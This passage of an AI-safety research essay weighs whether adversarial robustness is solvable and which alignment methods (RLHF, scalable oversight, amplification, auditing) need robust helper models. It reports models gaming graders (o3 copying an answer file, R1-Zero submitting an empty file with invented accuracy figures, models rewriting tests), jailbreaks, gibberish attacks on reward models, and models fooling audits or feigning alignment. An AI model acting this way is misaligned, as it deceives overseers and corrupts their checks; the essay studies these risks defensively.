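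The number of different defenses is much smaller still. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break defenses on their own, searched 612,495 preprints from the previous ten years and found 211 distinct defenses against adversarial examples with public code. It got the code to work for only 40 projects. The 211 is an undercount, since many teams never release their code, but it is still only about 1.5% of the length of Carlini's list.

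Money and staff are harder to count than papers, and the best available figures cover AI safety as a whole. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model labeled 2,328 as AI safety, of which 298 were mainly about adversarial robustness. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in only 10. These counts don't show how much money went to robustness.

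In a footnote to his 2023 agenda, Gleave called robustness crowded overall but added that researchers concerned with existential risk had paid it comparatively little attention. Paper counts help to check this. By Carlini's estimate, each of the three conferences received 50 to 100 defenses a year around 2020. If they accepted their usual 20% to 30%, together they published 30 to 90 a year. Yet the classifier found only 26 safety papers of any kind in 2020, which suggests that most work on defenses had little to do with the risks of advanced AI.

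That has partly changed. Papers on robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and safeguards together make up a third of the safety papers in the count. Gleave's example of a neglected topic was attacks with no limit on how much the input may change. At least two papers on Waseda University's list for August 2026 propose such attacks, one of them on robots, but neither proposes a defense.

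### Misdirected effort

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) argues that researchers wasted much of this effort because they had the wrong objectives. They tried to improve benchmark scores without testing their defenses rigorously, which rewarded quick fixes that only looked effective. Other researchers later broke more than 50 defenses from leading conferences, which left little to build on. They often used standard attacks that already existed when the defenses were published.

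Schwinn and colleagues worry that research on language models will repeat the pattern, partly because one check no longer works. Researchers can check an attack on an image classifier by removing the limit on how much it may change the picture. The attack should then always succeed, since it could replace a picture of a cat with one of guacamole. If it fails, something is wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without any limit, so researchers can't tell from a failure whether the defense is good or the test is broken.

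They want more researchers to work on smaller problems with clear answers. For example, researchers could test whether an attacker can make a model use a slur, which software can detect easily, instead of judging whether an answer is harmful. Or a developer could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret phrase. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists and could compare how well different attacks search for it. They also want shared leaderboards, more work on open models, and commercial models that stay unchanged for a guaranteed period.

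Simple tests can give false confidence. For instance, defenses against tiny pixel changes have failed against simple color changes. People also discovered by hand that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading language models, a weakness the automated attacks of the time had not revealed.

The diagnosis explains the broken defenses better than it explains the plateau. Image researchers already had a simple objective, and from 2020 they had a shared leaderboard with a standard attack, but the record then hardly moved for two years. Better measurement can keep researchers from spending years on defenses that don't work, but they still need a better idea.

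Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that few outsiders would re-test language-model defenses, because it takes so much time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve such defenses later the same year, but their team included researchers from three of the largest AI developers, so the prediction may still hold for most universities.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

In a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a way to estimate the chance of solving a problem when nobody knows how hard it is, even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D and remains completely unsolved until people have put in D units of effort, after which it is completely solved.

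A person this uncertain has little reason to think that D is more likely to lie between 10 and 100 than between 100 and 1,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, from the lowest plausible difficulty x to the highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Every doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success, but the first doubling might take one researcher a year, while a later one might take a thousand researchers.

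If z units of effort have failed, we can rule out every difficulty below z and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 100%. The chance that one more unit will solve the problem is then about

1 / (z × ln(y/z))

This assumes that the problem is soluble. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt allows for failure by adding p, the chance of success by the time effort reaches y. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, the value of one more unit of work is roughly

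B × (1/z) × p / ln(y/z)

The three parts correspond to the usual factors for choosing a cause: importance (B), neglectedness (1/z) and tractability (the rest). He also gives a version that uses current annual spending in place of z. For fusion, he supposes the world spends $5 billion a year, success would bring $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total effort has grown a hundredfold. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each extra dollar is worth 1,000/5 × 0.5/4.6, or about $22.

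### An illustrative calculation

Suppose we had started with a 30% chance that adversarial robustness is impossible and spread the other 70% evenly over the logarithm of the effort required, from 1 to 1,000,000 units. That range contains six tenfold steps, so each gets about 11.7 percentage points. These numbers are only illustrative.

If researchers have put in 1,000 units of effort without success, that rules out the first three steps, which held 35 percentage points of probability, and leaves 65. The chance that the problem is impossible rises to 30/65, or 46%. The next tenfold increase in effort has an 11.7/65, or 18%, chance of success, but it takes 9,000 more units.

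If most of those 1,000 units repeated earlier work and only 10 were effectively distinct, failure rules out just the first step, and the chance that the problem is impossible rises only to 34%. The next tenfold increase would then have a 13% chance of success and take 90 more distinct units.

The results depend heavily on the starting assumptions:

| Assumptions | Impossible, after the failure so far | Next tenfold increase succeeds |
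|---|---|---|
| Original example, 1,000 distinct units | 46% | 18% |
| Only 10 units were distinct | 34% | 13% |
| 10% chance of impossible at the start | 18% | 27% |
| 60% chance of impossible at the start | 75% | 8% |
| Difficulty could be as high as a trillion units | 36% | 7% |
| Difficulty was at least 100 units | 36% | 21% |

Each of the last four rows changes one assumption in the original example. The starting chance of impossibility and the highest plausible difficulty matter most and are also the hardest to estimate. The theorems on image classifiers give little reason to start with a very high chance of impossibility, but they don't supply a number.

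In the original example, failure makes it more likely that the problem is impossible, but it also raises the chance that the next tenfold increase will succeed, from 11.7% to 18%. This happens because we assumed a maximum difficulty, so as failure rules out the easier possibilities, the remaining probability is spread over fewer steps. Cotton-Barratt also discusses a Pareto distribution, which has no maximum. Under that distribution, if the problem were soluble, the chance of success in the next tenfold increase would stay the same however long people had failed.

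The calculation also leaves out some of what we know about robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law implies that ten times more computation for ordinary adversarial training would still leave image models well short of human performance. So if the next tenfold increase in effort has an 18% chance of success, nearly all of that chance must come from other methods.

It could also take a long time. The number of papers on the two lists grew by about 20% between September 2025 and September 2026. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about twelve years. An 18% chance over twelve years is about 1.5% a year, far too low for an alignment plan with a deadline.

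### Neglected problems and neglected ideas

In the illustrative calculation, one more distinct attempt is about 70 times as likely to solve the problem after 10 distinct attempts as after 1,000. This is the best argument for investing in a field whose researchers have repeated themselves. A field with thousands of papers could still be neglected if few of them tried anything new.

But the argument works only if a funder can find the new ideas. If 1,000 ordinary units produced 10 distinct ones, and the field doesn't change its habits, then 90 more distinct units will take 9,000 ordinary units. That effort gives the funder a 13% chance of success, compared with 18% if there had been no repetition. Repetition therefore lowers the chance of success for a funder who expects to support more of the same, but raises it for one who can pick out work that is really different.

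There is no good way to measure how much of the effort was distinct. The 211 defenses in *AutoAdvExBench* might suggest that about 1% of it was, but the other papers can still be useful. After 2022, researchers raised the record on the standard CIFAR-10 test by improving adversarial training with better images, and an attack paper can keep other researchers from pursuing a method that doesn't work.

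A problem can also be less neglected than it looks. Gleave suggests in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that a way to stop models from exploiting their reward models would probably also work on many other robustness problems. If so, the long record of failure on those problems is evidence that reward models are hard to make robust, even if few people have worked on them directly.

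Neglectedness tends to matter more than tractability in this framework because tractability depends on the logarithm of difficulty. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a problem with a 10% chance of being solved each time resources double. A problem one-tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10% chance. The essay concludes that few soluble problems are that difficult. In the illustrative calculation, one doubling has about a 5% chance of success after 1,000 distinct units and a 4% chance after 10, so the two cases differ far less in tractability than in neglectedness.

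The exception is a problem that is probably impossible, such as Cotton-Barratt's example of a perpetual motion machine, where p is so small that neglectedness can't make up for it. The tractability case against robustness research therefore depends mostly on whether robustness is impossible, or at least out of reach for a very long time.

### Two older fields

People often compare machine learning with older fields where attackers also kept winning. Gleave uses cryptography as a hopeful example. For a long time, codebreakers defeated nearly every cipher, and during the Second World War both sides read many of each other's messages. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Experts still believe its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard from 2001, is secure in practice.

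This history shows that a long series of broken defenses can end in one that lasts. It also shows the value of public testing. Cryptographers publish their designs and assume that attackers know everything except the key. Robustness researchers adopted the same standard when they gave attackers full access to a model.

But cryptographers have two large advantages. They can write down the function they use, and they can choose whichever one is hardest to break, as long as someone with the key can reverse it. A robust classifier has to match human judgments about cats and dogs, which nobody can write down as a function.

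Ciphers also let defenders increase an attacker's computation while adding little to their own. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, but hardly slows down the user. The newer standard's shortest keys have 72 more bits than the older one's, so trying every key would take about 5 × 10^21 times as long. Nobody has found anything like this for machine learning. When Howe and colleagues increased the computation for adversarial training, the attacker could keep up by increasing its own computation by a smaller proportion. A discovery that reversed this relationship would make cryptography a much better comparison.

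Software security is a more modest precedent. Gleave thinks that most major operating systems almost certainly still have flaws that would let someone take complete control of a computer over the internet, but finding one is now beyond most attackers. Language models may also be getting harder to attack without becoming fully secure, since the UK AI Security Institute's expert took far longer to jailbreak the newer of two leading systems.

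Flaws are harder to repair in neural networks than in ordinary software. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can often correct it and remove that flaw. Developers can't find a faulty line to correct in a neural network, so they have to retrain it on examples and hope it learns the general lesson. The Go programs didn't learn it when researchers trained them against a known attack.

Attackers can also use gradient descent against neural networks, and Carlini noted in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that they have no equivalent tool against compiled programs. Defenders can use gradient descent too, but they have to prevent every serious failure, while an attacker needs to find only one.

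Cryptography and software security are also both fields where defenders made progress. A fair estimate of how often defenders succeed after a long struggle would have to include the fields where they failed. The two histories show that robustness could improve a lot after a bad start, but not how likely this is.

### Expert probabilities

Gleave is one of the few researchers who have estimated the odds of solving adversarial robustness. In his 2023 agenda, he gave a 20% chance that someone would solve it before transformative AI, 45% that someone would solve it afterwards, and 35% that no one ever would.

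He hoped an early solution might come from a sudden insight or from gradual progress as models became more capable. A later solution seemed more likely because people would have more reason to pay for it. Once much of the world economy depended on vulnerable AI systems, spending on robustness could match all of today's spending on information security, and AI systems could do part of the research. Attackers would have better tools too, so he thought defenders would gain most if there was a solution that was hard to find but even harder to break.

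His definition of success was generous. He would count the problem as solved even if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into giving them 10% more in a trade, provided they couldn't cause a catastrophe. If he had required models to make no exploitable mistakes, his probabilities of success would presumably have been much lower.

Gleave gives robustness a 65% chance of being solved eventually, but only a 20% chance of being solved before transformative AI. A late solution (45%) is therefore more likely than no solution (35%). This supports his advice not to rely on robustness more than it supports giving up on the research. Anyone who expects transformative AI sooner than he did should lower the 20%, since there would be less time to find a solution.

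Later judgments from researchers in this debate have mostly come without numbers. Carlini was gloomy in his 2024 talk, while Gleave had become more favorable to adversarial training by the end of that year. In 2025 Schwinn and colleagues called language models a "fresh start" for the field, and pointed out that filters can use the meaning of a prompt or an answer to detect an attack, which wasn't possible with tiny changes to pixels. Rando and colleagues were more pessimistic. These statements don't show whether expert opinion as a whole has changed, and none gives a probability that could replace Gleave's.

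### Partial gains and other uses of the money

A low chance of solving robustness doesn't show that the research is a poor investment. The usual framework multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness to find what an extra unit of work would achieve. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* defines importance as the benefit from solving a further share of the problem, and tractability as the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neither definition requires a complete solution.

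Cotton-Barratt's fixed difficulty also leaves out the value of partial progress, so it is a poor fit for robustness, which comes in degrees. A filter that makes an attack take a week instead of an hour has some value even if the attack still works. In a third essay, Cotton-Barratt turns from single problems to whole research fields, where people can benefit from many separate advances. He had already said he expected benefits there to grow roughly with the logarithm of effort, so progress slows as a field grows but doesn't stop.

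Suppose a research program has a 2% chance of solving robustness completely, worth 100 points, and a 50% chance of making attacks ten times as expensive, worth 10 points. The full solution adds 2 points to the program's expected value and the partial gain adds 5, so someone who asked only whether the program would solve robustness would miss most of its value.

Partial gains in robustness are worth much less where one failure ruins everything, as it might with a reward model that training constantly optimizes against. The same research could therefore be a good investment for protecting a chatbot but a poor one for protecting a reward model.

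The funder also has to weigh the program's 7 points against what else the money could buy. If a different safety project would bring 20 points for the same cost, the funder should choose it, even though the robustness work is worth doing. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 298 conference papers on adversarial robustness but only 9 on control, which aims to keep people safe even if a model is trying to cause harm. This makes control look more neglected, though the count leaves out preprints and reports, where a lot of safety research appears.

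Work on robustness may also speed up AI progress. Gleave warns that one of the easiest ways to make a model more robust may be to make it more capable in general. A funder who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly would have to weigh that against the benefits. He recommends that safety researchers aim to close the gap between a model's typical and worst-case behavior, so that work that only improves both together doesn't count as a success.

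## Which alignment methods need robust models

Carlini's advice to avoid any "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem is a strong argument against some alignment methods but hardly applies to others, because the methods differ in how hard they search for a model's mistakes.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and his colleagues at FAR.AI rated five kinds of alignment methods by how able the main model is to exploit its helper model and how strong its incentive is to do so. They call the ratings subjective and did not base them on measurements.

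| Method | Helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a reward model | The reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | A model that judges answers, or helps people judge them | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | No model, only examples of human work | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification | Copies of an earlier, trusted model | High | Low | Medium |
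| Auditing tools | Automated tests, or tools that inspect the model's internals | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main model's ability to fool the helper model depends on the main model's computing power and on what it knows about the helper, which can range from a rough idea of the tests to a full copy of the helper's weights. Its incentive to fool the helper is strongest when it is trained on the helper's score.

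### Training against a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training then searches for the answers that the reward model scores highest, much as an attacker searches for a picture that raises a classifier's loss, but the answers don't have to resemble an original. RLHF therefore has a fairly direct form of the adversarial-example problem. Unlike an attack, the search will produce good answers if those score highest. It also starts from ordinary answers, and the developer can stop it early.

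In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before further optimization does harm. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward.

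They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence. To calculate it, take the trained model's answers, work out how many times likelier each has become since the start, and average the logarithms. If d is the square root of this number, the gain R in gold reward follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

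In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The constant α describes how fast true quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly exploitation cancels the improvement.

Under the first formula, true quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising after true quality peaks, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the decline. Gao and his co-authors chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

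Larger reward models had a lower β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and they interpret the fall in β as reward models grow as a steady gain in robustness. A larger main model did not exploit the reward model more.

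The experiment leaves out two dangers. A real reward model learns from people, who may prefer an answer that only looks right, but in the experiment the gold scores were correct by definition. The language models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

Reward models have improved a lot since 2022, but a strong search can still find meaningless text that they score above good answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) trained a language model to find such text. Its main target, which ranked first on a public benchmark for reward models, gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.48 and random text an average of −3.42. The gibberish averaged 33.64 in one version of the attack and 43.78 in another, where all 800 pieces outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.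 The attacker saw only the scores, which are also all that RLHF needs. But the attack deliberately searched for gibberish and removed the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, so the results show how the reward model performs without that protection.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. The helper is then partly ordinary software, and the main model can exploit it by reading the answers or changing the tests. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

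*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models from 2024 and 2025 on realistic tasks with shortcuts available. When asked to search a large log file for certain records, OpenAI's o3 found the grading program's answer file and copied the answers. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked its submission, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and handed in an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

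The models exploited their tasks between 0% and 13.9% of the time. The most informative comparison is between two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which its developer mainly fine-tuned on examples, exploited its tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. Gleave's argument predicts this difference. However, the two models' later training also differed in other ways, and each model faced only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls the comparison "suggestive" and warns against pooling rates from different tests or using them to infer that larger models cheat more.

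These figures come from tests of finished models, so they don't measure how often models exploit their scoring during training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that the problem is a structural result of optimizing imperfect objectives with capable models, and that further reinforcement learning doesn't correct it. The wide range of rates in Thaman's test suggests that training choices still matter a great deal. But the models that almost never cheated on the original tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so their low rates are less reassuring.

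### Fresh human feedback

In an online discussion of Gleave's agenda, one commenter objected that ordinary RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model as long as people keep rating answers during training. If the main model finds a flaw in the reward model, people will rate the flawed answers badly, and the reward model will learn from those ratings. It only has to be right about the answers the main model currently gives, not about every possible text.

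On this view, a less robust reward model needs more human ratings, and larger models seem to need fewer. The commenter thought the same reasoning applied to debate and similar methods. The commonly used penalty on KL divergence would also slow the main model's shift toward outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Any remaining exploits would make the product a bit worse, and companies would have good commercial reasons to fix them.

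Gleave agreed that the reward model's flaws don't matter if the main model ends up behaving well, and he thought an improved form of RLHF might be enough. But he doubted that the number of human ratings would stay manageable. People need to make relatively few corrections if the reward model generalizes well from each one, but if they have to correct most exploits one by one, the number could grow exponentially. The developer might then as well drop the reward model and train on human ratings directly. He also pointed out that deliberate adversarial training hasn't made models robust, so he saw no reason why the adversarial training that happens by accident in RLHF should do better.

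He expected this to get worse for superhuman models. RLHF currently brings out abilities that a model already has, which takes little training. Teaching a model to do something no person can do would take far more training, and collecting enough fresh ratings might cost too much.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much repeated feedback helps. In each of four rounds, a large reward model, again standing in for people, rated the latest answers. They then trained a new, smaller reward model and optimized against it. In the first round, true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergences.

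The objection is partly right, since repeated feedback prevented the collapse. But improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four in every design Wolf and his co-authors tested. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. Under their formula and some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the true reward, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen. Apart from the stand-in for people, the models in the experiment had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

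The number of ratings is a harder limit in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They study a simplified model in which a developer has M comparisons and limits the KL divergence to K. The largest possible gain in true reward then grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Ignoring constants, a developer who is short of data and wants to double the gain has to raise the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The safe amount of optimization, K, should grow only as fast as log M, so with a hundred times as many comparisons, K should rise by only about 4.6.

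The formula fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons very well (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model), although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). This result doesn't settle the dispute, because Aouad and colleagues chose all the comparisons in advance, while the objection relies on people rating new answers as the main model changes. Their theory also treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to the quality of the others, so rating one answer gives no information about similar ones. The limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, so in this simplified setting a more robust reward model couldn't beat it either.

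### The penalty for moving away

Gleave said the main reason he could see for RLHF not needing robustness was that the KL penalty might be enough. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward at a given KL distance from the initial model, though they thought this might depend on their settings.

The penalty is much better at blocking strange exploits than ordinary-looking ones. Suppose the starting model assigns each token in 2,000 tokens of gibberish a probability of one in a thousand. A model that always produced that text would have a KL divergence of about 14,000, far beyond the range in which Wolf's models collapsed. Suppose instead that 1% of the starting model's answers flatter the user and the reward model overrates flattery. A model that always flatters would have a divergence of about 4.6, less than best-of-n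 sampling produces with n = 1,000. A penalty strict enough to prevent this would also prevent most useful training.

The commenter also mentioned direct preference optimization, which trains the main model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that this would hide the problem instead of removing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports him, finding that such methods also over-optimize and that the results fit Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Removing the reward model doesn't help much if the main model learns the same mistakes from the same limited data.

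The two also disagreed about whether exploiting a reward model is dangerous or only wasteful. Gleave worried most that rewarding bad behavior, even temporarily, might create a part of the model that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or teach it to hide. Thaman describes a 2025 study by Anthropic that makes this more plausible. A model that learned to exploit its coding tasks during training also misbehaved more widely in some tests, including acts resembling sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims. Some countermeasures reduced the effect. In Wolf's experiment, a main model that had over-optimized was also hard to repair with later rounds of feedback.

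Fresh human feedback greatly reduces the need for a robust reward model when people can recognize bad answers and rate enough of them in time. Many current uses of RLHF probably meet those conditions, which would explain why it works as well as it does even though a thorough search can find answers that its reward models score wrongly.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is meant for tasks that people can't judge unaided. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. In recursive reward modeling, people use models trained earlier to help them rate the next one. The main model trains directly on the verdicts of the judge or the earlier models, so training pushes it to exploit them as strongly as RLHF pushes a model to exploit its reward model.

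Scalable oversight methods are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the resulting mistakes are harder to correct. In ordinary RLHF, people are supposed to catch the reward model's mistakes, but they use scalable oversight when they can't reliably do so. Gleave points out that these methods can protect against an answer that would trick a person, but not against one that tricks both the person and the AI helping them.

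Debate has a partial remedy, since each debater is rewarded for exposing the other's tricks. But two debaters trained from the same base model could share a blind spot, as KataGo did with the copies of itself it trained against.

### Imitation and amplification

Imitation learning comes closest to avoiding the problem. The main model learns to reproduce examples of human work, and no helper gives it a score that it could inflate. The nearest equivalent to reward hacking is memorizing the examples too closely, which Gleave considers fairly harmless. A model trained this way could still develop aims of its own and hide them from later checks, and users could still jailbreak it, but the training doesn't search for errors to exploit. However, such a model can do little more than the people it imitates.

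Iterated amplification is meant to get past that ceiling. The developer starts with a model that imitates people and seems safe, and has it split a hard question into parts and pass them to copies of itself. The developer then trains a new model to imitate the whole group's answers, and repeats the process. The helper is the earlier model, which has good information about its own weaknesses. Its ability is therefore rated "high", but it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail.

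This requires good performance in something closer to the average case than the worst case, though the average has to be extremely good. If a question were split into 1,000 sub-questions, each with an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer, about one in ten such questions would have at least one harmful sub-answer. A single bad answer can affect every answer that builds on it, and the next model then learns to imitate the result.

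Go programs are a rough analogy for amplification, because search improves on a network's judgment and training then teaches the network to match the improved version. Gleave's team first found an attack that beat KataGo 99% of the time when KataGo played without search, but searching only 32 positions was enough to defeat it. Their later attack still won 76% of games against KataGo's deepest search. Amplification may correct the mistakes that a little search can catch while leaving others that persist even with much more search.

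### Auditing tools

An auditing tool checks the main model without training it. It might search for inputs that make the model misbehave, or examine the model's internals for signs of hidden aims. If developers use the tool only once, at the end of training, the main model gets no practice at fooling it. To fool it anyway, the model would need to recognize that it was likely to be checked, have some reason to pass dishonestly, and guess how the check worked.

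But if an expensive model fails an audit, the company will probably adjust the training and try again rather than discard the model. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model and the audit misses each one with 10% probability, independently. After ten attempts, there is about a 65% chance that at least one has passed. Retrying in this way selects for misaligned models that the audit misses, even though nobody trained on its results.

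The risk is highest if an auditing tool's results become part of the training signal. For example, if a developer rewards a model for having internals that look human-like, training could produce internals that pass the tool's check while a hidden code determines the model's behavior. Masked gradients in adversarially trained image models are a similar failure. Auditing tools have the adversarial-example problem only to the extent that their results feed back into the model they check.

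One advantage of tools that inspect a model's weights is that the model has less control over its weights than over its answers. It may still influence the weights indirectly if its actions affect its training data.

### Fault-tolerant alignment

Developers who expect some helper to fail can try to keep the failure from ruining the main model. The simplest precaution is to separate the two by denying the main model access to auditing tools, running the checks in a closed environment, and keeping the results out of training. This works well for audits, but it can't fully protect a reward model or a debate judge, because the main model has to learn from their scores.

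Limiting privileges has the best experimental support. When Thaman removed shortcuts from the test environment, for instance by taking away access to the grader's files, exploitation fell from about 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied a model that could edit its own tests and learned to replace them with ones that always passed. The paper tried to correct this by intervening in the model's internals, but acknowledged that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler. File permissions can't stop a model from exploiting a reward model with flattering answers, though, since writing them takes no special access.

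Independent checks are useful if they fail on different inputs. Five checks that each miss 10% of exploits would together miss one in 100,000 if their failures were unrelated, but one in ten if the same exploits fooled all five. Attacks often carry over from one model to another, and a capable main model could combine tricks aimed at several helpers. The Go attack won only around 3% of games against the other two programs, but a member of Gleave's team learned to beat one of them often by adapting the strategy over a few games.

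Using several reward models also helped less than expected from the arithmetic. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of reward models from successive rounds and found no significant gain over using the latest one, although combining them worked better with larger ones. The reward models all came from the same family, so they may have made many of the same mistakes. Adversarial testing and inspection of a model's internals would probably have fewer mistakes in common.

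Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an attacker model to exploit a reward model and a detector model to spot the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. When the attacker learned to game coding tasks, it also became more sycophantic. A detector trained on one kind of task helped against exploits in others, which is encouraging for defenders. But the detector is another helper model that the main model may learn to fool.

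Developers can also optimize less strongly against a helper. They could start with a model that imitates people and use the reward model only to choose among a small number of its answers. This keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the starting model's, with a KL divergence of about log n − 1 when the number of answers, n, is large. But generating many answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Gleave suggests training a second model to imitate the selected answers, which would avoid generating many answers each time.

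He also suggested returning the main model to an earlier version whenever the reward model improves. The reward model would then only have to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. If the retrained main model behaved very differently from the one it replaced, that would suggest the replaced model had found an exploit. In Wolf's experiment, going back to the original model in every round was the most robust choice, though it gave up the improvements that continued training might have brought.

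Finally, a helper model can be wrong without causing a disaster. Gleave imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block past certain stickers, and −10 for crashing. A car trained on it might delay its passenger by circling the block, but it would still be penalized for crashing.

### The part that still has to work

Even with all these precautions, some component must still be trusted. Part of it can be ordinary software that controls which files a model may open and where its results go. Such software is easier to repair than a neural network.

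The harder part is judging whether the main model's work is good. People can do this for tasks they understand, if they have the time. For work beyond human ability, some model has to help, and that model must be hard to fool. Separation and limited privileges can't remove this need, because the developer has nothing reliable to train on if no judge can tell a good answer from a clever exploit.

They can, however, make the judge's task much easier. If attempts succeeded as often as those of the paid attackers who tested Anthropic's final filter, ten million attempts would find dozens of weaknesses. If the main model got only a hundred tries at a separate check with the same failure rate, the chance of an exploit would be about one in 2,000, though a model that understood the check could do much better. The number of tries still greatly affects the risk, and developers have a lot of control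 over it.

Of the five methods, plain imitation comes closest to needing no robust helper, but it leaves little hope of superhuman ability. A final audit needs some robustness, but far less than a reward model that scores every step of training. Even with every precaution, reward-model training and scalable oversight still need a judge that stays reliable under a search for its mistakes. Fault-tolerant methods therefore limit the need for robustness to a smaller component, but they don't remove it for superhuman work. "Do not depend on robust models" is too strict a rule for any plan that trains a model beyond what people can check. More realistically, a plan could depend on one or two such models, allow as few attempts to exploit them as possible, and arrange for somebody to notice when they fail.
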